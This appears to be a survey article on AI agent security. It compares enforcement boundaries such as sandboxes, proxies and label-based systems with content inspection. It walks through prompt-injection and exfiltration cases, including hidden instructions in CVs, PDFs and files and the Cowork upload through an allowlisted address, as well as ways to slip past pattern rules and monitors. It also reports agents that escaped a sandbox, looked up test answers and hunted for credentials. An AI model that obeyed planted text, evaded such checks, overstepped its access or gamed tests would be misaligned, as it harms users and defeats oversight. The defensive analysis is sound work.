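# Enforcement boundaries and content inspection in the security of AI agents

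## What an agent is and two ways to limit it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through tools such as a shell (the text interface for giving a computer commands), a browser or an email account. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to read, an agent also changes files, sends messages and starts programs. To do this, it often reads text from strangers and holds passwords or keys. Security engineers limit the harm it can do in two main ways. They build boundaries that restrict what the agent can reach, and they inspect what it reads, writes and does.

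### Tool calls, prompt injection and exfiltration

The word "agent" long had no settled meaning. The programmer Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, collected 211 definitions before settling on a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes that loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model combines standing instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request into one text, the prompt. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is one requested action with its arguments. In Bolin's example, the call names the shell tool, and the arguments are the folder to work in and a command that prints a file. The software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the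 model produces a message for the user, sometimes after hundreds of calls.

The model only proposes a call, and separate software executes it, as *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) notes about OpenAI's hosted agents. Other software can therefore intervene before the call takes effect. A weakness of the loop is that tool output enters the same prompt as the user's request.

Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker plants instructions in text that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Databases once had a similar flaw, which programmers fixed by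 keeping commands separate from data. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C doubts that anyone will ever fix the flaw completely and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with few privileges manipulates into using its greater ones. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from four other countries, describes a procurement agent in this position. An attacker who takes over one minor tool in its workflow can modify contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because the trusted agent carried out every action.

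Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*, distinguish direct injection, where the attacker writes into the prompt itself, from indirect injection, where the attacker hides instructions in outside material such as a web page or document. They also include an unintentional kind, where a badly worded request or a long conversation shifts the agent's behavior. Since nobody plants anything, this is closer to a model error than an attack.

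Many injections aim at exfiltration, which OpenSSF's glossary entry *Exfiltration* (2025) defines, in wording taken from a US government standard, as the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". Email is the obvious route. *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) lists less obvious ones, such as writing the stolen data into a web address or putting a secret in the note that accompanies a code change.

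### Three sources of harm

Agents also do damage when nobody attacks them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, which the developer of the Claude models published in May 2026, distinguishes three sources of harm:

- Misuse by the user, out of malice or carelessness. A user may tell the agent to bypass an annoying check, or to run a destructive command that the user does not understand.
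- Misbehavior by the model, meaning a harmful action that no one asked for. Anthropic reports Claude models that escaped a sandbox (a restricted environment for running programs) in order to finish a task, and others that searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test.
- Outside attackers, who use prompt injection as well as conventional attacks on the software that runs the agent.

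An agent can misbehave without any hostile aim. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use, as a helpful person in a hurry might.

These sources can also overlap. For example, an attacker can email an employee a prompt to paste, so that the harmful instruction comes from an honest user. A defense that had to identify the cause before acting would often get it wrong. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) therefore treats the agent as untrusted throughout and seeks guarantees that hold whether the call resulted from an attack, a model failure or ordinary work on the task.

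### A coding agent with a key on the same machine

Suppose a coding agent works in a project folder on a developer's laptop. A secret key that gives access to the company's servers is stored elsewhere on the laptop. The agent has an email tool and is allowed to contact one outside server, a package registry from which programmers download shared code. The developer asks the agent to fix a failing test.

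Any of the three sources can lead the agent to leak the company's key. The developer, wanting to work from home, might tell the agent to email the key to a private account. The agent might find the key while debugging an error and paste it into a support request. Or the documentation of a downloaded package might contain a hidden instruction to send the key to a stranger. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) works through almost the same attack, with the instruction hidden in a PDF that a research assistant retrieves.

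This setup is ordinary, and it has all three parts of what Willison named the "lethal trifecta". *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) explains the term to mean that an agent is structurally exposed when it has access to private data, processes untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. Better prompts alone do not remove the exposure, because the model cannot reliably tell planted instructions from genuine ones.

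### The two definitions

An enforcement boundary is a mechanism outside the model that fixes which resources and actions an agent can reach, regardless of the model's output. For the coding agent, one such boundary is a sandbox that contains only the project folder, so no command inside it can open the key. Another is a network proxy, a program that relays all outgoing traffic. Its allowlist, the list of destinations it permits, contains only the registry, and it refuses all others. The proxy is a choke point, the single place through which all actions of one kind must pass. A mail tool that accepts only colleagues' addresses is also a boundary. Xu and colleagues report that OpenAI's containers hold only placeholders for credentials, and that the proxy inserts the real values into outgoing traffic only for approved destinations. Anthropic's reason for keeping secrets outside the sandbox is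 that a credential that never enters it cannot leak from it, whichever of the three sources is involved. In computer security, the long-standing ideal for such mechanisms is the reference monitor, which checks every access, resists tampering and is small enough to verify.

Content inspection means judging the substance of a message, file, action or reasoning trace (the working text a model produces before it acts) in order to allow, block or flag it. One example is a filter that searches outgoing mail for text that looks like a key. Such filters have long been used in data loss prevention. Other examples are a classifier that scans web pages for planted instructions and a judge, which is a language model that reads a proposed action and returns a verdict on it.

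Suppose the coding agent writes two emails to the same colleague, one with a question about the test and one with the key. The address rule will either allow both or block both. Content inspection can allow the first and block the second if it recognizes the key.

### Three questions that run together

Other authors divide defenses differently. Díaz and colleagues distinguish deterministic "policy engines" from defenses that use AI models to reason about risk, and hold that neither is enough alone. They divide defenses by whether the rule is fixed or learned. A developer post from Google lists three hard guarantees outside the model: cryptographic signatures, a sandbox without network access, and fixed validation rules for the model's input and output text. The validation rules are as fixed as the sandbox, but they work on text and fail when it takes a form their writers did not foresee.

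Mechanisms for limiting an agent differ in three separate ways. They can base decisions on identity and destination or on substance, their rules can be fixed or learned, and they can block or only alert. An enforcement boundary applies a fixed rule about who is acting, on what, and toward which destination, and it blocks actions that violate the rule. An allowlist that only logs violations is therefore not an enforcement boundary. Content inspection applies a fixed or learned rule to the substance of the content, and it may either block or alert.

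A good argument for fixed rules is that they are repeatable. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) holds that a policy must give identical outputs for identical inputs. Otherwise the same sequence of actions could pass on one run and fail on the next, and nobody could verify an audit log or state a compliance guarantee. But repeatability doesn't make a rule correct, since a fixed rule that misses an attack will miss it every time.

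The choice between blocking and alerting predates AI agents. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), from the US standards institute NIST, defines an intrusion detection system as software that monitors events for signs of an incident, and a prevention system as one that can also try to stop the incident. Administrators could usually turn prevention on or off for each type of alert. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses both approaches in its auto mode. According to Anthropic, a probe scans tool output for planted instructions. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the prompt and passes the output on. A separate classifier judges proposed actions and can stop them. The warning helps only if the model acts on it, and the attacker is trying to steer that same model.

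### Hard cases

| Mechanism | Decision rests on | Rule | Outcome | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rule over command text | Substance | Fixed | Blocks | Inspection |
| Judge with the power to block | Substance | Learned | Blocks | Inspection, with a boundary that holds the action |
| Proxy that checks a session token | Identity | Fixed | Blocks | Boundary |
| Person approving each step | Substance | Human judgment | Blocks | Inspection, with a boundary that holds the action |

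A pattern rule inspects content, but it is the easiest control to mistake for a boundary. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) studies a layer of 174 regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. The layer checks each proposed action against them and returns allow, warn, block or review. It resembles a boundary because its rules are fixed and it uses no model output other than the action itself, but its verdict depends on how the action is written. For example, a pattern that blocks any command containing the name of the key file will stop the plain command but miss a script that assembles the name from two halves. Yang acknowledges that anyone familiar with the patterns can phrase a harmful action to get past all 174. In a sandbox that does not contain the key, neither the command nor the script can reach it.

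A workable test is whether an agent can achieve the same effect by changing the wording. If it can, the mechanism is content inspection. A ban on purchases above $500, an example from Díaz and colleagues, is an enforcement boundary by this test because the amount is part of the effect. An agent could still split the purchase in two, and only a limit on total spending would prevent that.

Auto mode's classifier is a judge that can block actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the surrounding software removes the agent's explanations and all tool output so that they can't influence the verdict. The classifier judges the substance of a call by deciding whether the user authorized it, while the mechanism that makes the call wait for the verdict is a boundary. The product's deny rules are also a boundary, and they take effect before the classifier runs, according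 to its configuration guide. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes "hard denies", a category for actions, such as exfiltration, that the company designed the classifier never to approve. Despite their name, hard denies can miss such an action, because the classifier must first recognize it as one.

An enforcement boundary can also be mistaken for content inspection. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files. Anthropic placed a proxy there that opens each request to the company's servers and passes it only if it carries the session token issued to that machine. The proxy is a boundary because it uses what it reads to identify the sender, and the documents in the request don't affect its decision. If engineers added a scan of those documents for secrets, the proxy would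 both enforce a boundary and inspect content.

Asking a person to approve each step combines enforcement and inspection. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission systems, counts it as deterministic enforcement, alongside automatic checks that involve no AI. This is true of the mechanism that holds the action until someone clicks, but deciding whether to approve the action is inspection, and people often do it poorly. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The overall refusal rate may be too low for careful developers working on their own code, since Anthropic was making the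 case for its own product and testers in a practice environment have less to lose. These caveats don't explain the decline over a session as easily. Even attentive users may miss some violations, because *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out that they may not know which files are sensitive, for instance when one with an innocuous name sits in a shared folder.

Some mechanisms combine both kinds, with one supplying input to the other. In the PDF attack, the gate that *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* proposes refuses the email partly because the key carries a "confidential" label, without evaluating the message itself. If an administrator assigned that label based on the file's location, the mechanism is entirely an enforcement boundary. If a classifier assigned it after reading the file, the gate also depends on content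 inspection, and it lets through any confidential file that the classifier fails to label.

If the coding agent emails a plain copy of the key to a colleague, the address rule lets it through, but a filter may catch it. If the agent emails a disguised copy to a stranger, the filter may miss it, but the address rule stops it. A disguised copy sent to a permitted address can get past both. The value of combining the two layers depends on which harms get past only one, which get past both, and how often harms get past both.

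## Enforcement boundaries and what they can guarantee

An enforcement boundary does not depend on wording, so it can give guarantees that hold however an agent disguises what it sends. But each guarantee covers only certain policies and rests on assumptions about the mechanism's implementation. Computer security researchers had worked out much of this before language models existed.

### The reference monitor

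In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described the new threat as a malicious user who could run programs on the machine to take over its operating system. Locked rooms and encrypted lines don't stop someone who already has access to the machine. An AI agent with a shell is in a similar position, since it can also write and run its own programs.

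Anderson doubted that testing could show such a system to be secure. Groups of experts known as tiger teams had been trying to break into existing systems, and every known attempt had succeeded. Even a failed attempt would have proved little, because the result depended on the team's skill and could not rule out flaws the team had overlooked. The same caution applies to a defense for agents that stops every attack in a benchmark.

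The alternative is to send every access through one mechanism, the reference monitor, and to make sure that this mechanism is sound. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, apply Anderson's three requirements to the tools of an agent. For the coding agent, they come to this:

- The monitor is always invoked. A rule on the mail tool fails this requirement if the agent can also send email from the shell.
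- Nobody can tamper with it. A rule stored in the project folder fails, because the agent can edit files there.
- It is small enough to verify. Narisetty and colleagues note that a language model that writes the rules strains this requirement.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles, four of which matter most for agents. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, which is the requirement that the monitor is always invoked. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple. Ordinary use rarely exercises improper access paths, so finding mistakes there requires inspecting the code line by line, which is practical only if there isn't much of it. Fail-safe defaults means refusing access unless a rule permits it. Least privilege means giving each program only the access its task requires.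 To fix a failing test, the coding agent needs the project folder and the package registry, but not the key.

Saltzer and Schroeder warned that people who concentrate on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat may become falsely confident in the system as a whole.

### What a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect monitor can't enforce every policy. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies the limit for mechanisms, such as firewalls and reference monitors, that watch a running program and stop it when its next step would violate the policy. These mechanisms can act on what the program has done so far and is about to do, but not on what it will do later or would have done with different data.

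Schneider defines a policy as a test on the whole set of runs that a program could produce. Because a monitor has only one run in front of it, a policy it can enforce must meet three conditions:

1. The policy judges each run separately. In symbols, there is a test p on single runs such that a set of runs Π satisfies the policy exactly when p(σ) is true for every run σ in Π.
2. If a partial run fails p, every continuation of it fails too. Otherwise the monitor would have to let a violation pass in the hope that later steps would repair it, and the program might stop before they did.
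3. Every run that fails p already fails after a finite number of steps, so there is a moment at which the monitor can act.

Policies that meet all three conditions are called safety properties. Informally, they require that nothing bad has happened so far. "The agent contacts only the registry" is a safety property, since a single request to another server permanently violates it. "The agent eventually fixes the test" is not, because any unfinished run might still succeed.

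The result sets only an upper limit, because there are also some safety properties that a monitor cannot enforce. One reason is that a monitor may be able to observe an action but not prevent it. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, uses this distinction to give a more exact version of the theorem.

Information-flow secrecy fails the first condition. Suppose the coding agent reads the key and then downloads package A from the registry, but would have downloaded package B if the key had started with a different digit. Nothing the agent sends contains the key, yet anyone who can read the registry's log learns something about the key. A monitor that observes a single run can't detect this leak, because the run looks exactly like an innocent one and differs only in what the agent would have done with another key.

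A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter policy that is a safety property. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after the program has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and in the second it refuses every message. This would stop the coding agent from leaking the key by message, but it would also stop the agent from downloading a package once it had opened its first source file. In the extreme case, a policy that forbids every run would prevent all leaks, but the agent could do no work. Much of the engineering described below is a search for rules that are strict enough to enforce but leave the agent useful.

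Monitors do combine well. If two of them watch the same program, together they enforce both policies.

### Sandboxes, virtual machines, proxies and credentials

A process sandbox restricts what one program, and everything it starts, can do on a computer. Claude Code uses existing sandboxes for macOS and Linux. Anthropic says that sandboxed commands can read files and write within the workspace but have no network access by default. With sandboxing, users saw 84% fewer permission prompts because the agent could run most commands without asking.

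With these defaults, the coding agent could still read the key stored elsewhere on the laptop, and only the lack of network access would stop a command from sending it out. A stricter sandbox that contains only the project folder also stops the agent from reading the key.

Claude Code's history also shows that a sound check can fail because it isn't always invoked. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in which the program acted on a project's contents before asking the user whether to trust the folder. In the most direct case, an attacker put a settings file containing a command into a shared project, and Claude Code ran the command at startup. Anthropic fixed the flaws by delaying these actions until the user agrees to trust the folder. Another weakness remains by design. A process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and a persuasive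 injected prompt or a tired user can lead that process to run a command outside the sandbox.

A virtual machine isolates more. The one in Claude Cowork has its own operating system kernel, files and list of running programs, and it can reach only the folders the user shares. Two of its six isolation mechanisms operate outside that kernel, so they would hold even if the agent gained full administrator rights inside the machine. Running the coding agent in such a machine would keep the key out of its reach but would not protect the project, since the agent needs to change the project's files. Cowork reduces this risk somewhat by letting users share a folder as read-only, or as writable without permission to delete.

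This isolation has drawbacks besides startup time. Anthropic first ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so any startup failure made the product unusable. It then moved the agent's loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Companies also found that their security software could no longer observe what the agent was doing. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterward, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

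The coding agent's default-deny proxy, which permits only the registry, applies fail-safe defaults to the network. If an administrator forgets to list a necessary site, a download fails and someone complains. If the proxy worked from a list of forbidden sites, a forgotten entry would leave that site reachable, and probably nobody would notice.

The proxy is a choke point only if the sandbox or virtual machine blocks every other route, and it does not prevent harm through destinations it permits. It also adds code that can contain mistakes. Across Anthropic's products, the widely used isolation components proved dependable, while the company's own allowlist proxy failed.

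An agent may still need to use credentials that engineers keep outside its sandbox. In Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the host computer's password store. The virtual machine receives a token with narrower rights for one session, and revoking it leaves the user's credentials intact. If the coding agent had to deploy its fix to the company's servers, a proxy could insert the server key into those requests, as OpenAI's proxy does. The agent might still misuse the servers during the session, but it could not give anyone the key for later use elsewhere.

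### Rules on each tool call

Sandboxes and proxies usually apply the same limits to every task, although the access an agent needs varies. Sending an email is appropriate when the developer has asked for one, and suspicious when the task is to fix a test. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, present a system that writes a separate policy for each task and checks every tool call against it:

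1. A language model reads the user's request and writes a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and the arguments for which to allow or forbid a call.
2. Ordinary code compares each call with the rules. It applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that matches no rule. The agent receives an error message and can continue with the task.
3. After a call returns, the language model may propose a new policy that takes account of the result.
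4. A solver, which is a program that checks logical formulas mechanically, determines whether the new policy would permit any call that the old one refused. If not, the new policy takes effect immediately. If so, it needs approval.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The initial policy permits only a search for that email, in which Alice requests a summary of recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Reading the messages and posting the summary require new permissions, so the solver reports that the policy would expand, and someone has to approve the change. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows automatically and permits posts only to that name. One of the messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if this instruction leads the model that writes the rules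 to permit the forwarding, the solver will report that the new policy permits more than before, and the approver can refuse.

Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, an update from P to P′ takes effect without approval only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P). The set of allowed calls therefore cannot grow between approvals.

AgentDojo is a benchmark that simulates office work, banking, travel booking and Slack, with instructions planted in the data that the agent reads. On this benchmark, Progent reduced the attack success rate (the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal) from 39.9% to 1.0%. The agent still completed its ordinary tasks about as often. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

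These figures are weak evidence about monotonic confinement, because the test setup automatically approved every expansion to simulate a careless user. The low rates mostly show that GPT-4o wrote good rules. The rate on AgentDojo was 2.5% when the researchers kept the initial policy throughout, and zero when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so such reviews need not take much time. But the result depends on the reviewer. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that planted text may cause an update to loosen them.

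Such rules work well for the coding agent's email recipients, but shell commands are harder to restrict. The shell tool's single argument can contain an entire program, so a policy must either forbid the shell or fall back on inspecting the command's text.

### Labels that record where data came from

Progent checks the arguments of a call but doesn't record where they came from, so it can't distinguish an address that the developer typed from an identical one on a stranger's web page. Labels can preserve this difference, and the method is old. Saltzer and Schroeder describe ADEPT, a system that marked each output with the highest classification of anything the program had read.

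CaMeL, which a team led by Edoardo Debenedetti published in 2025, uses labels and also separates planning from reading. One model receives the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a program for the whole task. A second model reads untrusted text and extracts the values that the program needs, but it can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its origin and permitted readers. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against the policy.

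Suppose the developer asks the coding agent to email a colleague the error message from the failing test. The program will run the test, extract the message and send it to the colleague. An instruction planted in the test output might corrupt the message, but it can't add a step or change the recipient.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL solves 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeds. It uses about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) measured a much larger drop in tasks solved without an attack, from 82.7% for the undefended agent to 38.0% for CaMeL. They used a different model, GPT-4.1, and nobody was available to approve actions that CaMeL had blocked.

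CaMeL also requires the steps of a task to be set in advance, which is rarely possible in debugging because each result determines what to try next. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of their comparison on open-ended tasks for this reason. CaMeL doesn't keep data fully secret either. Its creators demonstrated two leaks, including one in which an attacker causes an error whose occurrence reveals something about private data.

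FIDES, by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, lets the agent choose its next step as it works:

1. Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it.
2. When data is combined, the result gets the more cautious labels. Anything derived partly from untrusted text is untrusted. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, only B and C may read a text based on both. Since nobody can reliably trace which part of a prompt influenced a model's output, the output takes the combined labels of the entire prompt.
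3. Before a tool call, fixed code checks the labels. One policy permits consequential actions only if the call and its arguments are trusted. Another permits sending data only if every recipient may read it.
4. A single untrusted web page in the prompt would therefore block most later actions. To avoid this, FIDES stores such results in variables and shows the model only their names. The model can pass a variable to another tool without reading its contents.
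5. If the model needs a fact from a hidden text, a separate model without tools reads it and can answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which is too little for a planted instruction, so a policy may accept it.

If the coding agent used FIDES, the hostile package documentation would go into a variable, so the planted instruction would never reach the model that plans the work. If the agent still tried to email the key, FIDES would check the key's label and block the email to any recipient who wasn't entitled to read the key.

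Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than complete secrecy. It rules out direct flows of labeled data to the wrong place, but not leaks through the agent's choices, such as the choice between packages A and B. To prevent those leaks, FIDES would essentially have to forbid any publicly visible action after the agent has read something confidential. Costa and colleagues reject this rule, which is close to Schneider's ban on sending after reading, as too restrictive.

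With the policy checks on, no attack in AgentDojo succeeded against FIDES. With the checks off, 21 succeeded, compared with 152 against a basic agent. But with GPT-4o, FIDES completed only 59.0% of office tasks and 52.5% of banking tasks, while an unprotected basic agent completed 75.0% and 98.8%. Adding the same checks to the basic agent would have reduced its completion rates to 37.0% and 37.5%. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, used the variables more skillfully and completed more tasks.

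The perfect security score depends partly on the labels. Costa and colleagues labeled a data field untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack uses it. A company deploying such a system doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted, whereas a fail-safe default would treat it as untrusted.

### Checking effects at the isolation boundary

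Progent, CaMeL and FIDES check the calls that an agent makes through its declared tools. If a coding agent writes a script and runs it, the script can open files and connections without making separate tool calls. Kairos, which Hempel and colleagues published in October 2026, moves the check to a monitor at the edge of a small virtual machine. Whether the agent uses a tool, a shell command or its own script, its actions reach the monitor as file operations or network requests. The agent doesn't have to be modified, so the method also works for closed products.

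The monitor handles each effect in this order:

1. If a rule set by the operator forbids the effect, the monitor refuses it.
2. The monitor checks whether the values that steer the effect, such as a destination or a command, match something from a trusted source. It also checks whether the destination may receive the data. If both checks pass, it releases the effect.
3. In all other cases, a language model or a person decides. Where possible, the monitor holds the effect in the meantime and lets the agent continue on a temporary copy of its files.

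Hempel and colleagues distinguish confinement from authorization. Confinement means that every outside effect passes through the monitor, that none becomes irreversible before release, and that a refused effect never becomes visible outside. Confinement holds even if the agent is completely hostile, provided that there are no other channels, that the host and monitor work correctly, and that the company supplying the model doesn't collude with the attacker. Authorization means releasing only the right effects, and they offer measurements of it instead of a guarantee. For example, the monitor recognizes sensitive data by matching text, ignoring capitals and spaces. An agent that encoded such data before sending it to an approved destination would get past the monitor.

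The boundary itself is cheap. It adds about 1.9 milliseconds to a file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to a network request, far less than the model takes to produce its next step. Calls to the deciding model add 17.7% to the amount of text processed in ordinary use. The greater cost of strict rules is the work they block, as Hempel and colleagues found when they ran several defenses on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1:

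| Defense | Attack success rate | Tasks solved without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| Kairos, refusing all uncertain effects | Close to 2.7% | 42.7% |
| Kairos, with a model deciding uncertain effects | 2.7% | 85.1% |

CaMeL and the strict version of Kairos stop nearly all attacks, but each solves only about half as many tasks as the undefended agent. Kairos regains the lost tasks through content inspection, by letting a language model judge what the fixed rules can't settle. The trade-off is common. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that no defense strategy was strong in every respect and that better protection consistently took more time and computation.

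The table's results come from Hempel and colleagues' test of their own system, with one run per configuration. AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so there was no real boundary to monitor, and an adapter translated tool calls into events for Kairos. The success rates therefore measure Kairos's policy and its deciding model, but not its ability to catch a script. Still, Progent scored 11.5% here and 1.0% in its creators' own test, which suggests that a defense's score depends heavily on the models and the setup.

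### Attackers who adapt

AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, so a low attack success rate doesn't show that a defense would stop other attacks. Adaptive attackers study the defense first, and they have defeated several learned detectors that had excellent benchmark scores. Shi and colleagues did try three adaptive attacks on Progent, which raised the success rate only slightly.

In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues published an independent test. Their attack aimed at the one part of Progent that isn't deterministic, the language model that writes and updates the rules. The planted text described the harmful action as a harmless step that the user had already authorized, in the hope that the model would add it to the policy. Progent ran in its default configuration, which lets updates widen the policy. Averaged over three runs, the results on AgentDojo were:

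| Condition | Attack success rate | Tasks solved under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defense, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but that attack may have been weak. It succeeded less often than the standard one, probably because the gentler wording meant to deceive the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. Narisetty and colleagues used a single attack template, and one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, both ran the agent and wrote the rules. They tested only eight user tasks in each of three settings. In one setting, office work, no attack succeeded even without a defense, so only the other two can show whether the defense helped. The researchers also work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on this kind of enforcement. The defense required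 about 15 times as many model calls per task.

Results from the AutoDojo benchmark, quoted by Hempel and colleagues, support the same conclusion. In this benchmark, a language model rewrites each injection over six rounds, with no feedback except whether the last attempt worked. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 52.4% of attacks succeeded without a defense, 7.7% with Progent, and 8.8% with Kairos. The attacks that got past Kairos were mostly in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow the instructions in a document.

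Both tests support the view that fixed enforcement is harder to defeat than a detector, but neither used a strong attacker. Narisetty and colleagues did not try attacks that use the model's weights to find effective wording. They also did not try to reach a harmful goal using only calls the policy allows, which would leave the monitor with no violation to block.

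## Why a boundary alone is not enough

Anyone who wants to rely on boundaries alone has to show more than that the boundary holds. Written out, the argument has four premises:

- Every route by which the agent can affect the outside world passes through the boundary.
- The rules forbid every course of action that the operator wants to forbid.
- The mechanism applies the rules correctly, and the agent cannot change it.
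- Nothing that the rules permit can do serious harm.

If all four are true, the agent can't do serious harm, whatever its model produces.

The history of database injection supports the argument. Narisetty and colleagues point out that programmers ended these attacks by keeping commands separate from data, not by getting better at recognizing malicious queries. Alderson argues in *ai safety vs security* that a fix for database injection that worked 99.99% of the time would still leave a vulnerability. But separating commands from data closed one known flaw in a language with a strict grammar. A boundary around an agent has to hold for everything the agent can do with its tools, and each of the four premises has failed in a real product or a published test.

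### Files that left by an approved route

In Claude Cowork, a proxy checks the virtual machine's outgoing traffic against an allowlist. The list has to include Anthropic's own address, because the product can't work without calling the company's servers. An outside party reported to Anthropic that an attacker could use this address to steal files. In the reported attack, a malicious file in the shared folder carried hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account in Anthropic's file storage. The proxy let the upload through because its destination was on the list.

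The virtual machine kept Claude away from the rest of the computer, and the proxy applied its rule correctly. "The sandbox worked perfectly," Anthropic wrote. But the proxy's rule restricted only where data could go, and the files went to a permitted address.

Anthropic concluded afterward that an allowlist entry is better understood as a grant of capabilities than as a filter on destinations, its earlier view. Permitting an address permits every function the agent can reach there, which in this case included uploading files to any customer's account. Anthropic closed the gap with the proxy that accepts only the session's own token.

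The coding agent's package registry raises the same problem. Programmers mostly download from a registry, but if it also accepts uploads, the agent could publish the key inside a package. A rule that allows only downloads would stop this. To write such rules, someone has to know what each permitted address offers and keep checking, since the owner of a remote service can change it at any time.

Attackers can also use some permitted sites to receive stolen data or deliver code. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) analyzes EchoLeak, an attack in which an email led Microsoft 365 Copilot to put a user's data into the web address of an image. The user's program fetched the image through a permitted Microsoft Teams address, which forwarded the request to the attacker. Willison (2026) describes a flaw in ChatGPT, since fixed, in which a page accepted code only from a few approved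 sites, but one of them, YouTube, had a service that could return code supplied by an attacker.

Finer rules can limit what an agent does at an address. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes an agent with limits on which service it could call but not on whose reservation it could change. CoSAI recommends tying every permission to a particular person, action, resource and condition, and narrowing delegated rights at each step of a chain.

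Even with such rules, some permitted actions are harmful only because of their content. The coding agent has to change the project's files to fix the failing test. It could repair the fault, delete the test or add a hidden weakness to the code, and all three are writes to the same folder. A rule that blocked writes to that folder would prevent the repair as well as the sabotage.

### One payment too many

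Rules can also fail when each action is acceptable but the sequence is not. In an example Dongol takes from AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to pay a bill that contains a planted instruction to pay the attacker as well. The agent pays the attacker and then the bill. Each call is an ordinary use of the payment tool, but the task required only one payment.

To state exactly what went wrong, Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent. Both follow the same plan under the same monitor, but the reference reads untrusted text only as data and never obeys it. For each run τ, T(τ) lists the trusted inputs, such as the user's request. TE(τ) lists the trusted inputs together with the agent's effects, such as payments, in the order they occur. Dongol then considers any two runs of the real agent for which

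T(τ₁) = T(τ₂) but TE(τ₁) ≠ TE(τ₂).

Something other than the trusted inputs, normally the attacker's text, must have changed what the agent did. The agent has relative integrity if the reference could also have produced each of the two records, perhaps after reading different untrusted text. In the banking case, the agent makes one payment after reading an honest bill and two after reading the planted instruction. No bill can make the reference pay twice, so the agent lacks relative integrity.

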